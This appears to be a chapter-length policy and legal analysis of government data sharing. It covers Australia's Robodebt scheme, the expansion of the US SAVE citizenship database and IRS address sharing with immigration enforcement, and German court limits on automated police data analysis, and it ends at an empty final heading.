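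The Australian government budgeted for Robodebt to save nearly $4.8 billion, but the scheme saved about $406 million and cost about $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. These figures come from the July 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes. The report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

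The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and was confident there had been other such deaths. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, could not say how many.

### The legal advice that Cabinet didn't see

According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials in Human Services' compliance branch, who were under pressure to do more checks, proposed averaging in June 2014. They cited a section of the Social Security Act that allows it only in specific circumstances. They weren't lawyers, and the commission found no evidence that they knew then that their plan was unlawful.

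Late in 2014, lawyers at Social Services who knew the Act advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with it. The department told Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law. It didn't hand over the written advice, although government rules on legal services required it to take reasonable steps to do so.

In January 2015, Human Services removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from a briefing for ministers. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a version in February that still mentioned the need for legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet's spending committee in March stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. Ministers could not have learned from that statement that the scheme relied on averaging.

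Human Services designed the method and ran the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for the law, so each department could point to the other. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told the commission that she hadn't known Human Services would go ahead with averaging. The commission accepted this but concluded that she had avoided asking too closely because the minister wanted the proposal. This is the problem of many hands, but some officials also worked to keep others from finding out.

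### The ombudsman and the tribunal

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, began an inquiry in January 2017. His office asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. One of the lawyers who wrote the 2014 advice had just given the department a new opinion, this time saying that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The department sent the Ombudsman's office the new opinion and withheld the 2014 advice.

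Meanwhile, Human Services had given the ombudsman the briefing that Morrison signed, which mentioned legislation. When the ombudsman's office asked about this, Social Services sent both opinions and falsely said that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet Social Services' concerns. The ombudsman's report, published in April, relied heavily on Social Services' assurance that the scheme was lawful. Both departments then cited the report as a defence.

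The ombudsman had seen the 2014 advice before he published. He could also have sought his own legal advice, used his powers to compel answers or sent the question to a tribunal. In 2019 his successor drafted a passage on the scheme's legality, but removed it after the head of Human Services told him the legal position was "not uncertain". The commission found that she had no proper basis for this statement.

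The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, came closer to stopping the scheme. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and told Human Services to recalculate the debt in that case from fortnightly pay records. The department didn't appeal, though an appeal might have produced a public ruling that applied to the whole scheme. The tribunal didn't publish first-level rulings like Carney's, so other recipients couldn't cite his, and the department had to correct only one person's debt at a time while it went on averaging everyone else's income.

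Staff and outside advisers raised concerns too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. PwC consultants wrote a critical report that the department never formally received. In 2018 Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz whether averaging was lawful. It paid for the draft advice but never had it finalised or told the minister about it.

### The court cases

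In February 2019, a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Five days later, Human Services recalculated the debt. The commission concluded that the department did this to avoid a ruling on averaging. Government lawyers advised in March that Masterton had a good case, but the department took five months to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, about the scheme as a whole. By then Deanna Amato had brought a second case.

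The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on September 24. The human services minister didn't see it until October 29, and Social Services got it on November 7. On November 19 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone, and lawyers filed a class action the same day. The government closed the scheme in June 2020. It reduced all averaged debts to zero, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

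In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of about $112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest for some of those affected. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of them new to the class action's lawyers. In 2024 two members of the class applied to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or didn't care whether they were.

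The government agreed to a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. Justice Beach approved it on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After $35 million goes to the company that helped fund the litigation, the compensation averages at most about $3,500 per registered person. People who repaid more than they owed can take $1,750 without evidence, or apply for more if they can document their losses. Relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death linked to the scheme can also claim. The administrators expect to make the last payments by July 2028.

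The settlement compensates people for income averaging but not for the burden of proof alone. Someone who got a letter, found her old payslips and then owed a debt calculated from them gets nothing. Five people objected to this exclusion, but Beach ruled that it was fair.

### What the corruption inquiry found

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate, according to Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”*. The NACC began an investigation in April 2025 and published the results on March 11, 2026. NACC (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while the departments were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017.

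The NACC didn't refer either of them to prosecutors. A criminal court couldn't use key admissions they had made during the investigation, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, among them Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services when the scheme began.

Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, argued that the new report cleared him of misleading Cabinet. He also said it supported his account that averaging was a longstanding practice, which the Royal Commission had rejected as untrue. But using averaging occasionally, alongside other evidence, is very different from using it alone on a huge scale. The Royal Commission's main criticism was that Morrison had failed to ask why the proposal no longer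 said legislation was needed. A minister can fail to ask that without being corrupt, and in June 2026 Beach still described the scheme as a case of ministerial incompetence.

### What the tax office should have asked

None of the six worked at the tax office, which had supplied the data. Tax officers commit an offence if they disclose someone's tax information unless a legal exception applies. The office relied on an exception for administering social security law, and the government argued that the office didn't have to know exactly how Human Services would use the data.

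This argument has some merit, since tax officials aren't experts in benefits law, and an agency that had to check the legal reasoning behind every request for its data would share very little. But the Royal Commission doubted that an officer could be satisfied that a disclosure was for a lawful purpose without being told how the other department would use the data. It found "a serious question" about whether the disclosures were lawful.

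The tax office knew that its figures covered a full year, so without seeking a legal opinion it could have asked whether Human Services, the benefits department, would treat them as fortnightly income. In late 2016, after complaints and news coverage, it began asking how Human Services was handling the data, but the data exchange continued.

The two agencies had already had a written protocol since 2004, which required staff to review each discrepancy by hand and Human Services to destroy data it no longer needed. The department had stopped doing the reviews and had kept old matches, which it used to build a backlog of about 860,000 discrepancies for the scheme to process. The privacy regulator had funding to oversee some of the government's data matching, but it carried out three narrow assessments of the agencies instead of an investigation, so it couldn't compel them to produce documents.

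The Royal Commission recommended legal advice on the whole exchange of tax records, from the tax office's disclosure to the benefit decision, and a joint review of the protocols. It also recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that departments have a legal duty to help the ombudsman. The NACC reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on the budget process and the ombudsman.

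The yearly match has also changed since 2019, when the benefits agency began using payroll data that employers report each time they pay staff. This data suits a fortnightly benefit much better, but its timing doesn't settle whether the tax office may lawfully share it, and government lawyers have identified legal problems with the new exchange as well.

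## US federal records: the SAVE citizenship database and tax data for immigration enforcement

In Australia, nobody publicly asked whether the tax office had been allowed to share its records with the benefits department until a Royal Commission did. In the US, agencies are meant to consider that question before the sharing starts, because the Privacy Act of 1974 bars a federal agency from disclosing a person's record, even to another federal agency, unless the person consents in writing or one of the Act's exceptions applies. In 2025 the federal government connected an immigration database to Social Security records and gave immigration officers some taxpayers' addresses, and opponents sued over both.

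### The Privacy Act and its matching rules

In the 1960s, a proposed national data centre would have combined various federal agencies' records in one computerised collection. Carl Kaysen, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told senators in 1967 that the centre would identify people, probably by Social Security number. The public outcry was immediate, Congress held hearings, and the proposal was abandoned. Congress later passed the Privacy Act to prevent anything similar, as Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

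The Privacy Act requires agencies to keep records accurate and complete enough to treat people fairly, and it lets people see and correct their own records. Its most contested exception allows disclosure for a "routine use". This means disclosing a record for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected", regardless of how often the agency does so. The wording sounds much like Europe's purpose limitation rule.

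American judges disagree about what "compatible" means. Two appeals judges in Washington wrote in 1993 that a new use is compatible if it doesn't conflict with or frustrate the original purpose. Other appeals courts have required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the two purposes. Suppose a pension office gave its address list to a fire department that wanted to post safety leaflets. The leaflets wouldn't interfere with anyone's pension, so the disclosure would pass the looser test, but it would probably fail the stricter one because fire safety has little to do with pensions.

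An agency that wants a new routine use must first publish a notice explaining who will receive the records and why. It must tell Congress and give the public at least 30 days to comment. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the plan, whereas San Diego's council had to approve police cameras.

Under rules Congress added in 1988, a federal agency must sign a written agreement with another agency or a state before giving it records for a data-matching programme, and the recipient generally can't pass the records on. If a match suggests that someone isn't entitled to a benefit, the agency normally has to verify the result independently and let the person contest it before cutting payments. Robodebt's debts, which were calculated from averaged income, would very likely have failed that standard. But the rules mainly concern federal benefits and the pay of federal employees, so they may not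 cover a check of voter rolls.

The 1988 law also states that nothing in it authorises a national data bank, the direct linking of agencies' computer systems, or matching that no other law permits. It does not ban these things, but an agency that wants to link its database with another's needs authority from some other law.

### The order against information silos

On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate "information silos". It told agency heads to give officials chosen by the president or the agencies full and prompt access to unclassified records, to remove internal rules that blocked sharing between agencies, and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim was to find waste, fraud and duplicated work. Separate databases do hide some of these problems, as when one agency keeps paying a person whom another has recorded as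 dead.

An executive order can't override an Act of Congress, and this one applied only as far as the law allowed. Still, it required officials to justify keeping records apart, whereas the Privacy Act requires them to have a reason for sharing a record.

Five days later, Trump signed an order on elections. It told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give state and local officials a free way to check registered voters' citizenship, and told the Social Security Administration (SSA) to make its databases available for these checks.

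### A benefits check opened to voter rolls

DHS already had a system for checking immigration status, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). Congress ordered its creation in 1986 so that state benefit offices could check immigrants' eligibility. Licensing offices used it too, and some states had used it to check voters since 2005. It searched mainly DHS's own immigration records. Officials normally had to enter a DHS-issued number, such as an alien registration number, and could check only one person at a time.

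In May 2025, DHS connected SAVE to SSA's master file of everyone with a Social Security number. Officials could then search by that number or its last four digits, and SAVE could return results on citizens born in the United States, most of whom had never dealt with immigration officials. That month, DHS also let officials upload a list of people, such as a state's whole voter roll, and check them all at once.

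A state election office fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth, full Social Security number or its last four digits, and the reason for the check. DHS sends these to SSA, which reports whether the name, date of birth and number match its file. SSA also reports the person's place of birth, whether the file lists them as a citizen, and whether they have died. If the state supplied only four digits, SSA gives DHS the whole number.

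When SSA's file lists someone as a citizen, SAVE reports that to the state and the check ends. When the file suggests otherwise and a DHS number is available, SAVE searches other federal systems, and staff may review the results by hand. Without a DHS number, the automatic search stops and SAVE requests more information from the state. Under the standard agreement, the state must then contact the voter for proof of citizenship.

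SAVE handled about 25 million queries in the 2024 fiscal year and 200 million in 2025, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in his dissent in the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Twenty-seven states use it to check voters and ran some 60 million such checks between January 2025 and April 2026.

DHS had published a notice for each earlier change to SAVE but launched this one without one. In internal reviews that July and September, DHS staff wrote that the change was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. The two agencies published notices only in October and November, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the League of Women Voters, which registers voters, had sued.

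### Citizens listed as foreigners

SSA's citizenship records can become outdated when immigrants naturalise. An immigrant who gets a Social Security number while working on a visa is recorded as a foreigner. If she later becomes a citizen, she doesn't have to tell SSA until she replaces her card or claims a benefit, and the old entry does her no harm until then. SSA warned that the information is accurate for its own programmes, but "if used later for other purposes, it may not be current". Robodebt's income figures were also accurate for their original purpose but unreliable for the later one.

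Texas ran its voter roll through SAVE in 2025 and sent the names of flagged voters to county officials to check. Officials in Travis County found that some of them had already proved their citizenship. For those voters, the state therefore held better evidence than the federal record it relied on, but it hadn't compared the two before referring them to the county.

Four members of the League of Women Voters, all naturalised citizens, said in sworn statements that they had 30 days to prove their citizenship. Two did so and stayed on the voter roll. The state cancelled the registrations of the other two, one of them without her knowledge, and both were still off the roll when they made their statements. A League member in Virginia had tried and failed to correct the SSA record before the November 2025 elections.

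Four cases show that the error happens, but not how often. As with plate alerts, even a small error rate can produce a list that is mostly mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state uploads 10 million voters, of whom 1,000 aren't citizens and 500,000 are naturalised citizens. If SSA's entry is out of date for 1% of the naturalised citizens, SAVE flags 5,000 citizens along with the 1,000 noncitizens, so five in six people on the list are there by mistake. If DHS's further checks clear four-fifths of those citizens, 1,000 remain, and they still make up half the list.

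DHS could measure how often the flags are wrong by checking a random sample of flagged voters against naturalisation and passport records and publishing the result. Knowing how many citizens throw away a letter asking for proof would also help. Answering a letter takes a citizen an hour and causes some worry, so a list that is half wrong may justify sending one. It doesn't justify cancelling a registration because nobody replied, since the person may have moved or taken the letter for a scam.

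### Who may sue

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to suspend the changes in November 2025 because the plaintiffs hadn't yet shown irreparable harm. States then began acting on the results, and by the time Sooknanan ruled on the whole case, the plaintiffs could point to the four members from Texas.

The government still argued that the plaintiffs had no right to sue because the members hadn't suffered the kind of injury that federal courts recognize. It said that a person may never learn that one agency has sent her record to another, and that describing someone as a noncitizen after she has become a citizen is nothing like calling her a terrorist. It added that any harm came from state officials, who decide what to do with a SAVE result.

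Sooknanan rejected these arguments. She compared the disclosures to long-recognised wrongs such as breach of confidence, which means passing on what someone said in private. She also treated a false report of noncitizenship as close to defamation, because noncitizens who vote in federal elections commit a crime. Texas had announced that it would refer people to its attorney general if SAVE identified them as noncitizens and they had voted.

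The D.C. Circuit later found, on narrower grounds, that the plaintiffs likely had standing. Two League members, in Louisiana and Virginia, had outdated SSA records, and both states had agreed to use SAVE on their voter rolls. Because the states wanted the results in order to act on them, the judges thought it predictable that the two voters would have to prove their citizenship. That harm could still be traced to the federal government, even though the states had a part in the decision.

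Otherwise the problem of many hands could have left a wrongly flagged voter with nobody to sue.

### The ruling of June 22, 2026

Sooknanan set aside the new version of SAVE and both notices. She held that sending Social Security numbers and related records to DHS and to states broke a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act. She also held that DHS lacked the authority to build the system, that it violated the Privacy Act, and that the agencies had acted arbitrarily.

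The agencies had timed their notices so that the new uses would take effect as soon as the comment period ended. Sooknanan concluded that the public had no meaningful chance to influence the decision. Katsas replied in his dissent that the Act requires agencies to let people comment but does not require officials to weigh the comments, and that the agencies could have dropped the new uses later if a comment persuaded them. He may be right about the wording, but on his reading people learn from the notice what the agencies have decided and have little say in it.

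The judge did not decide several claims because she didn't need to rule on them, including one under the 1988 matching rules and one about whether the records were accurate enough. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether the government may lawfully use a citizenship file it knows is out of date.

### The duty to share and the duty to keep secret

The government asked the D.C. Circuit to restore the new SAVE while it appealed. On September 4 the court refused, 2 to 1. The majority, Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan and Judge Robert Wilkins, relied only on the Social Security Act.

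The government's main argument from the start was that another law required the sharing. Under a 1996 immigration statute, DHS must answer state and local agencies that ask about someone's citizenship or immigration status for a lawful purpose. Katsas found this important because states must keep accurate voter rolls, noncitizens may not vote in federal elections, and only the federal government has reliable information on immigration status. He argued that if the old SAVE couldn't confirm that a person born in Ohio was a citizen, it left states without a good way to keep their rolls accurate.

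The majority saw no conflict between the two laws, because DHS can answer a state's question without including confidential records. They pointed out that in the same 1996 legislation Congress had expressly let SSA match names and numbers for employers checking whether workers may legally work, and had specified what SSA could reveal and how employers could use it. It is hard to believe that the same legislators meant to permit a much larger exchange without mentioning Social Security records.

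After losing in June, the government added arguments about the confidentiality rule, which covers Social Security numbers and related records "obtained or maintained" under laws passed since October 1990. The government claimed that the rule didn't apply because SSA has issued the numbers since the 1930s and collected citizenship data since the 1970s. The majority answered that SSA keeps adding entries to each person's file, some under later laws, and that the government hadn't shown which entries SAVE used. It also doubted that Congress had meant to leave SSA free to publish everyone's number.

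Katsas had a good reply to that last point. Congress passed the 1990 rule together with provisions that let other agencies, such as the Department of Agriculture, start collecting Social Security numbers, so it makes sense that the rule was aimed at those agencies. Other laws may protect SSA's own files.

The government also argued that SAVE discloses only whether someone is a citizen or has died, since the state already supplied the name and number. This argument is weaker, at least for the exchange between SSA and DHS. When a state enters four digits and SSA returns nine, DHS learns five digits it didn't have. Even with a plain "match", DHS gets confirmation that a number belongs to a particular person.

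The majority said that the government had forfeited the new arguments by not raising them before Sooknanan ruled, and that it had then ignored her invitation to bring them to her afterwards. Katsas would have excused the lapse, partly because states would otherwise suffer for the federal government's mistakes in court.

### What counts as a compatible purpose

Katsas also addressed the Privacy Act question, which the majority did not. He thought SAVE's use of Social Security data was compatible with the original purpose under either test. SSA collects the data to determine whether people may work and receive benefits, and SAVE uses it to determine whether they may vote or receive other benefits. In his view, Sooknanan described the original purpose too narrowly.

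Whether checking voters counts as the same purpose depends almost entirely on how broadly a judge describes the reason SSA collected the data. If SSA collected it "to run Social Security", checking voters is a different purpose. If SSA collected it "to establish what people are eligible for", checking voters is the same purpose, but so is checking applicants for a fishing permit or public housing. Under a description that broad, the exception would cover most of what government offices do with records. A court that adopted Katsas's description would need another way to limit the exception, perhaps by asking whether a person who applied for a Social Security number could reasonably have expected the new use.

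Four states had sued DHS in 2024 because the old SAVE was too limited, and in late 2025 DHS settled by promising them searches by Social Security number and bulk uploads. After Sooknanan's ruling, a federal judge in Florida ordered DHS to keep that promise, the opposite of what Sooknanan had ordered. Katsas thought the conflict was a reason for the appeals court to decide the legal questions at once. The majority noted that DHS had signed the settlement voluntarily while the League's case was under way, and that the Florida court had enforced it without examining the League's claims. If such settlements took precedence, an agency could protect a disputed data exchange by promising it to a friendly state.

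### The Supreme Court's order

On September 25 the Supreme Court voted six to three to let DHS use the new SAVE for now. In an unsigned order, the majority stressed the harm done to the government when the lower court stopped it from using "the program it believes is best suited to the task", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court revives expansion of federal voter database* (2026). The majority also expected a limited effect on the November midterms, because federal law bars states from removing voters systematically in the 90 days before a federal election, though states could still look up individual voters.

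Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. She agreed with the lower court that the changes broke federal law, and thought bulk searches made states more likely to disenfranchise naturalised citizens. In her view, "burdening or disenfranchising even a few lawful voters" outweighed any harm to a government that probably lacked the authority to act.

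The majority saw blocking a programme that might be lawful as the serious error, while Jackson was concerned about running one that might be unlawful. She reasoned that if a state wrongly removes a voter before an election, that person can't cast the lost vote afterwards.

The Supreme Court's order in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) suspends Sooknanan's ruling until the appeals court decides the case and the Supreme Court resolves any further appeal. It doesn't settle whether the system is lawful. The Supreme Court's docket listed no later step as of November 29. But the 90-day restriction that limited the order's effect ended with the midterms, so states can again use bulk results for mass removals from voter rolls.

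### Taxpayers' addresses

Tax records have stronger protection than most federal data. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must keep them confidential unless a specific exception in the tax code applies, and claiming that a new use is compatible with the original purpose isn't enough. One exception allows the IRS to give certain information to officers who are personally working on a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must name the taxpayer, give their address and explain why the information is relevant.

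An agency that asks the IRS for a person's address must supply an address for that person. This helps the IRS pick the right person among many with the same name, and it stops other agencies from using tax files to look up people they can't find.

Most deportation cases are civil, so for ordinary deportations ICE couldn't rely on the exception that lets the IRS share tax data for criminal investigations. But wilfully staying after a final order to leave is a crime, and in April 2025 ICE and the IRS signed an agreement on data requests for criminal investigations of that kind. ICE then asked for the addresses of nearly 1.3 million people, and the IRS handed over about 47,000.

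Opponents brought several lawsuits, and appeals panels ruled differently mostly because the challengers asked them to examine different things. In February 2026 one panel refused to block the programme. That case was about the arrangement itself, in particular whether the tax code lets the IRS give ICE an address when ICE wants nothing else from the file, and the panel thought the challengers were unlikely to win on that point. In September another panel upheld a block.

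The case for blocking the data exchange rested on how the agencies had carried it out. A district judge found that the IRS had released most of the addresses without checking that ICE had supplied a valid address for the person, as the law requires. She also doubted that one official named on a request for more than a million people could be personally working on all those investigations.

Both conclusions can be right, because the tax code may allow a detective to request one suspect's address and still forbid an agency to request addresses for a list of a million names. The exception is designed for an officer working on a case, and the paperwork it requires is easy to complete for one person but almost impossible to complete honestly for everyone on such a list. SAVE had a similar obstacle before it allowed bulk uploads. Officials had to enter each person separately, and the effort discouraged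 them from checking people they had no particular reason to doubt.

Blocking further transfers leaves ICE with the addresses it already has, and may do little to restore taxpayers' trust. Immigrants without legal status can file returns using a special taxpayer number, and the IRS spent years encouraging them to do so. If they stop, the government will lose some of their taxes, and the addresses in its files will gradually go out of date.

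## Germany: the Constitutional Court's limits on police data analysis

In the SAVE case, American judges disagreed about how broadly to describe the reason the Social Security Administration had collected its records. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court leaves less room for that dispute because it takes the purpose of official data from the law that authorized their collection. For data from intrusive surveillance, it also asks whether the state could lawfully collect them again for the new use. These rules grew out of a case about a census, and they now limit how far police may combine their databases.

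### The census ruling of 1983

West Germany planned a census in 1983. The census law also let local councils use the answers to correct their registers of residents, and let officials pass some answers to other authorities. Many people protested, and the Constitutional Court suspended the census before it began. That December, the court accepted most of the questions but struck down the extra uses.

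The judges derived a new right, informational self-determination, from the constitution's protection of dignity and personality. In principle, it lets each person decide who may learn and use facts about her. The state can limit this right only through a law that makes the purpose clear. The judges reasoned that people who don't know what officials know about them may avoid things like joining a protest. They also wanted councils to keep their statisticians separate from their other departments. A tenant could then tell the census that her brother lived with her without the housing office finding out.

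The Federal Constitutional Court (1999) applied the rules on using data for a new purpose to telecommunications data that one authority passes to another. The receiving authority must need the data for its own purposes, and the law must set a proportionate threshold for sharing.

### The test for a change of purpose

The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) turned these principles into a detailed test when it reviewed the surveillance powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office. A use stays within the original purpose if the same authority uses the data for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, such as life or property. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), which restates the test, the Court says the authority may then use old data as a lead without showing fresh suspicion. For example, a burglary squad can reread a closed file for clues to a new burglary.

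Every other use is a change of purpose and needs a law that permits it. If the data came from intrusive surveillance, judges apply a test called the hypothetical recollection of data. They ask whether the constitution would let the state collect the data afresh, for the new purpose, by similarly intrusive means. The new use must protect interests, or help to solve crimes, about as weighty as those that justified the original collection. The required level of suspicion can be lower, because the data need only provide a specific lead. But police can reuse recordings from bugged homes and data from secretly searched computers only if there is again an acute or at least identifiable danger.

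A toll agency might photograph a lorry's number plate on a motorway at night, and a detective might want the record because someone stole televisions from a nearby depot.

The detective's request would move the data from the toll agency to the police, from charging drivers to solving crimes, and from protecting toll revenue to protecting the depot owner's property. Any one of these differences would count as a change of purpose, so the detective needs a law that lets police obtain toll records. If the toll law reserves them for charging, the request fails, however useful the record would be. By contrast, the GDPR's purpose limitation rule sometimes lets an organisation decide for itself that a new use is compatible with the old one.

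If a law does allow the request, a judge can consider how intrusive the original collection was. One photograph of a lorry on a public road reveals much less than a phone tap, so the new purpose need not be as serious as a murder inquiry. The judge then asks whether the police could justify putting up their own camera at that spot for this case. They plausibly could for an organised theft of freight, but it would be hard to justify for a stolen bicycle.

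The record must also offer a specific lead, as it would if a witness had seen a similar lorry leave the depot at two o'clock. The detective would have a much weaker case for requesting every plate recorded that month, because the records would show where thousands of uninvolved people had driven.

The court has also set different thresholds for different users of one shared system. Germany's police and intelligence services share a counter-terrorism database, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) ruled on when each may analyse it more extensively. An intelligence service may do so only when it needs the analysis to investigate a specific action or group. Police trying to prevent an attack need signs of an identifiable danger, and investigators trying to prosecute a crime need a suspicion based on specific facts.

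### What Hesse joined together

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought the program Gotham from the American company Palantir and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The next year Hesse passed a law to cover the program. The state government argued that police were missing warning signs because their databases were separate. It cited the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007 while investigators in different states failed to connect the killings.

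The platform automatically copied three police databases: law enforcement records, files kept for future investigations, and the case management system, which records almost everything police deal with, including complaints and traffic accidents. It also used phone connection data, the contents of seized phones and messages between police stations. Officers could request data from other states, federal agencies and foreign countries and, with a court order, from social networks.

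People who had only witnessed a crash were therefore in the same pool as suspected murderers. Asked about this in court, Hesse's interior ministry said nobody in the case management system was "uninvolved" in the police sense. At the time, 2,099 people had access to the platform, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

The judges held that analysing data from another authority is a change of purpose, even after the police have copied the data into their own system. Police can follow that rule only if each record is labelled with its source, and everyone at the hearing agreed that police weren't doing this in practice.

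### Why analysis is an intrusion of its own

On February 16, 2023, the court ruled on Hesse's law and a nearly identical one in Hamburg, which police there had never used. It held that automated analysis intrudes on the rights of everyone whose data the software processes, and that using data only for the purposes for which it was collected may not be enough to justify the intrusion. Linking records can reveal facts that no single database contained, such as a person's movements, habits and relationships.

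The judges noted that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the linking, and the work involved limited what police could learn. In an invented example, each person in the files has links to 20 others through a shared address, phone number or accident report. An officer who starts with one suspect has 20 people to look up after one step, up to 400 more after two and up to 8,000 more after three. At ten minutes each, the first 20 take a little over three hours, but the last 8,000 would take about 33 working weeks. No detective would do that for a burglary, so the effort protected people three steps away from the suspect, but software can make the same links in seconds.

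The court accepted that overcoming this limit is a legitimate aim, and that the software can find links that police couldn't find as effectively by less intrusive means. It objected that the two laws restricted the software too little.

### Data, method and threshold

The more the law lets police do with data, the more justification they need. Legislators can reduce the intrusion by limiting the type and amount of data, for example by excluding biometrics, information about witnesses or other agencies' records. The intrusion also depends on the method. Looking up one name in several files is mild, searching for statistical patterns without a suspect is more serious, and having software rate how dangerous a person is can be worse still.

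If the law allows a serious intrusion, police may use the analysis only to protect particularly weighty interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state. Specific facts, beyond general experience of crime, must also point to an identifiable danger. Police must be able to say what kind of incident may happen in the foreseeable future and who may be involved.

Legislators can relax one of these conditions if they narrow the data and methods used. They may then let police respond to an identifiable danger of lesser but still considerable crimes, or act earlier to protect the weightiest interests. If the software gives police only information they could realistically have found by hand, the ordinary rules on the purposes for which data may be used may be enough.

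The judges were most concerned about self-learning systems. Such software can refine police profiles or create new ones, and it can become so detached from its original programming that nobody can check how it reached a result. The court allowed police to use it only with special procedural safeguards. To let police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, a law must explicitly rule out self-learning systems.

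Hamburg argued that its law was milder than it looked, because legislators had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to exclude such software, and because current technology had limits. The judges found no real difference between the two words. They also held that a law must be judged by what it permits, even if police don't plan to use every power it grants.

The Hesse and Hamburg laws both allowed police to analyze data to prevent serious crimes in "justified individual cases", a threshold far below an identifiable danger. The court struck down this clause in Hamburg's law but let Hesse keep using its version until the end of September 2023 under strict conditions, including a written explanation for each case. About 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 annual cases had relied on the rejected clause. A separate clause on averting specific dangers remained in force.

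### New laws and new complaints

The ruling led to more police analysis laws. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of legislation across Germany as federal and state lawmakers set out to meet the court's conditions. The detectives' association BDK had welcomed the court's clarification that police may use automated analysis to prevent serious crimes.

Hesse amended its law and, on December 13, 2024, lifted restrictions on AI. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) criticised the amended law in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, an opinion for the court from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that has long opposed such surveillance. They point out that the law lists the kinds of data police may include but excludes only recordings from bugged homes and data from full covert computer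 searches. The law allows more complex analysis for more serious cases without defining the permitted methods. If it lets police use self-learning software before there is an identifiable danger, it contradicts the 2023 ruling.

Health data can now also reach the platform. Psychiatric clinics in Hesse must warn the police before releasing some patients confined as a danger to others, and must send the information needed to assess the risk. A clinic's warning about one patient may be justified, but Kurz and colleagues object that the same information can then enter a general police analysis. They want the law to exclude all health data.

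Bavaria's version of Gotham, called VeRA, has been in full operation since 2024. It can draw on police databases and the registers of foreigners and weapons, according to Blätter's *Palantir*. Police used it almost 100 times between September 2024 and mid-May 2025, and more than 20 of those uses were for purposes such as property crime, not the serious threats politicians had cited (heise online's *Palantir*). The civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) filed a constitutional complaint in July 2025, arguing that Bavaria's law barely limits the data police can include. It makes a similar argument in its complaint against Hesse's amended law. Both cases were pending in September 2026.

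Baden-Württemberg set aside €18.5 million for its own platform in 2025 and 2026, according to heise online's *Missing link*. Members of the Landtag, the state parliament, asked whether criminal defendants could inspect information the software had produced, a right that defendants in Shanghai lack for the 206 System. The Greens, who lead the state government, had accepted the plan, reportedly in exchange for a larger national park. In 2026 their members voted overwhelmingly to cancel the Palantir contract immediately, but the government under Cem Özdemir kept it, according to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, a collection of reports by the news site netzpolitik.org.

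The same reports describe a new police law in Saxony and a challenge to Berlin's law before the city's own constitutional court. North Rhine-Westphalia's data protection commissioner doubts that her state's rules are lawful. Much of the political argument is about Palantir, but a German supplier's software would have to meet the same constitutional test.

The federal government wants such powers for national agencies too. In May 2026 it sent the Bundestag a bill on digital police powers, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), and a companion bill on terrorism. Another Bundestag bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*, would add data analysis across cases to the criminal procedure code, so investigators could use it to solve past crimes as well as to prevent new ones.

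The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) called the interior ministry's earlier drafts largely unconstitutional. The plans were still drafts at the end of August, and Rohrbach's *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (2026) criticised them for leaving open how to prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and give people effective legal protection. On September 25 the Bundestag passed a separate law for the Federal Police, which guards borders and railways (ntv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026).

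### Do the limits block useful links?

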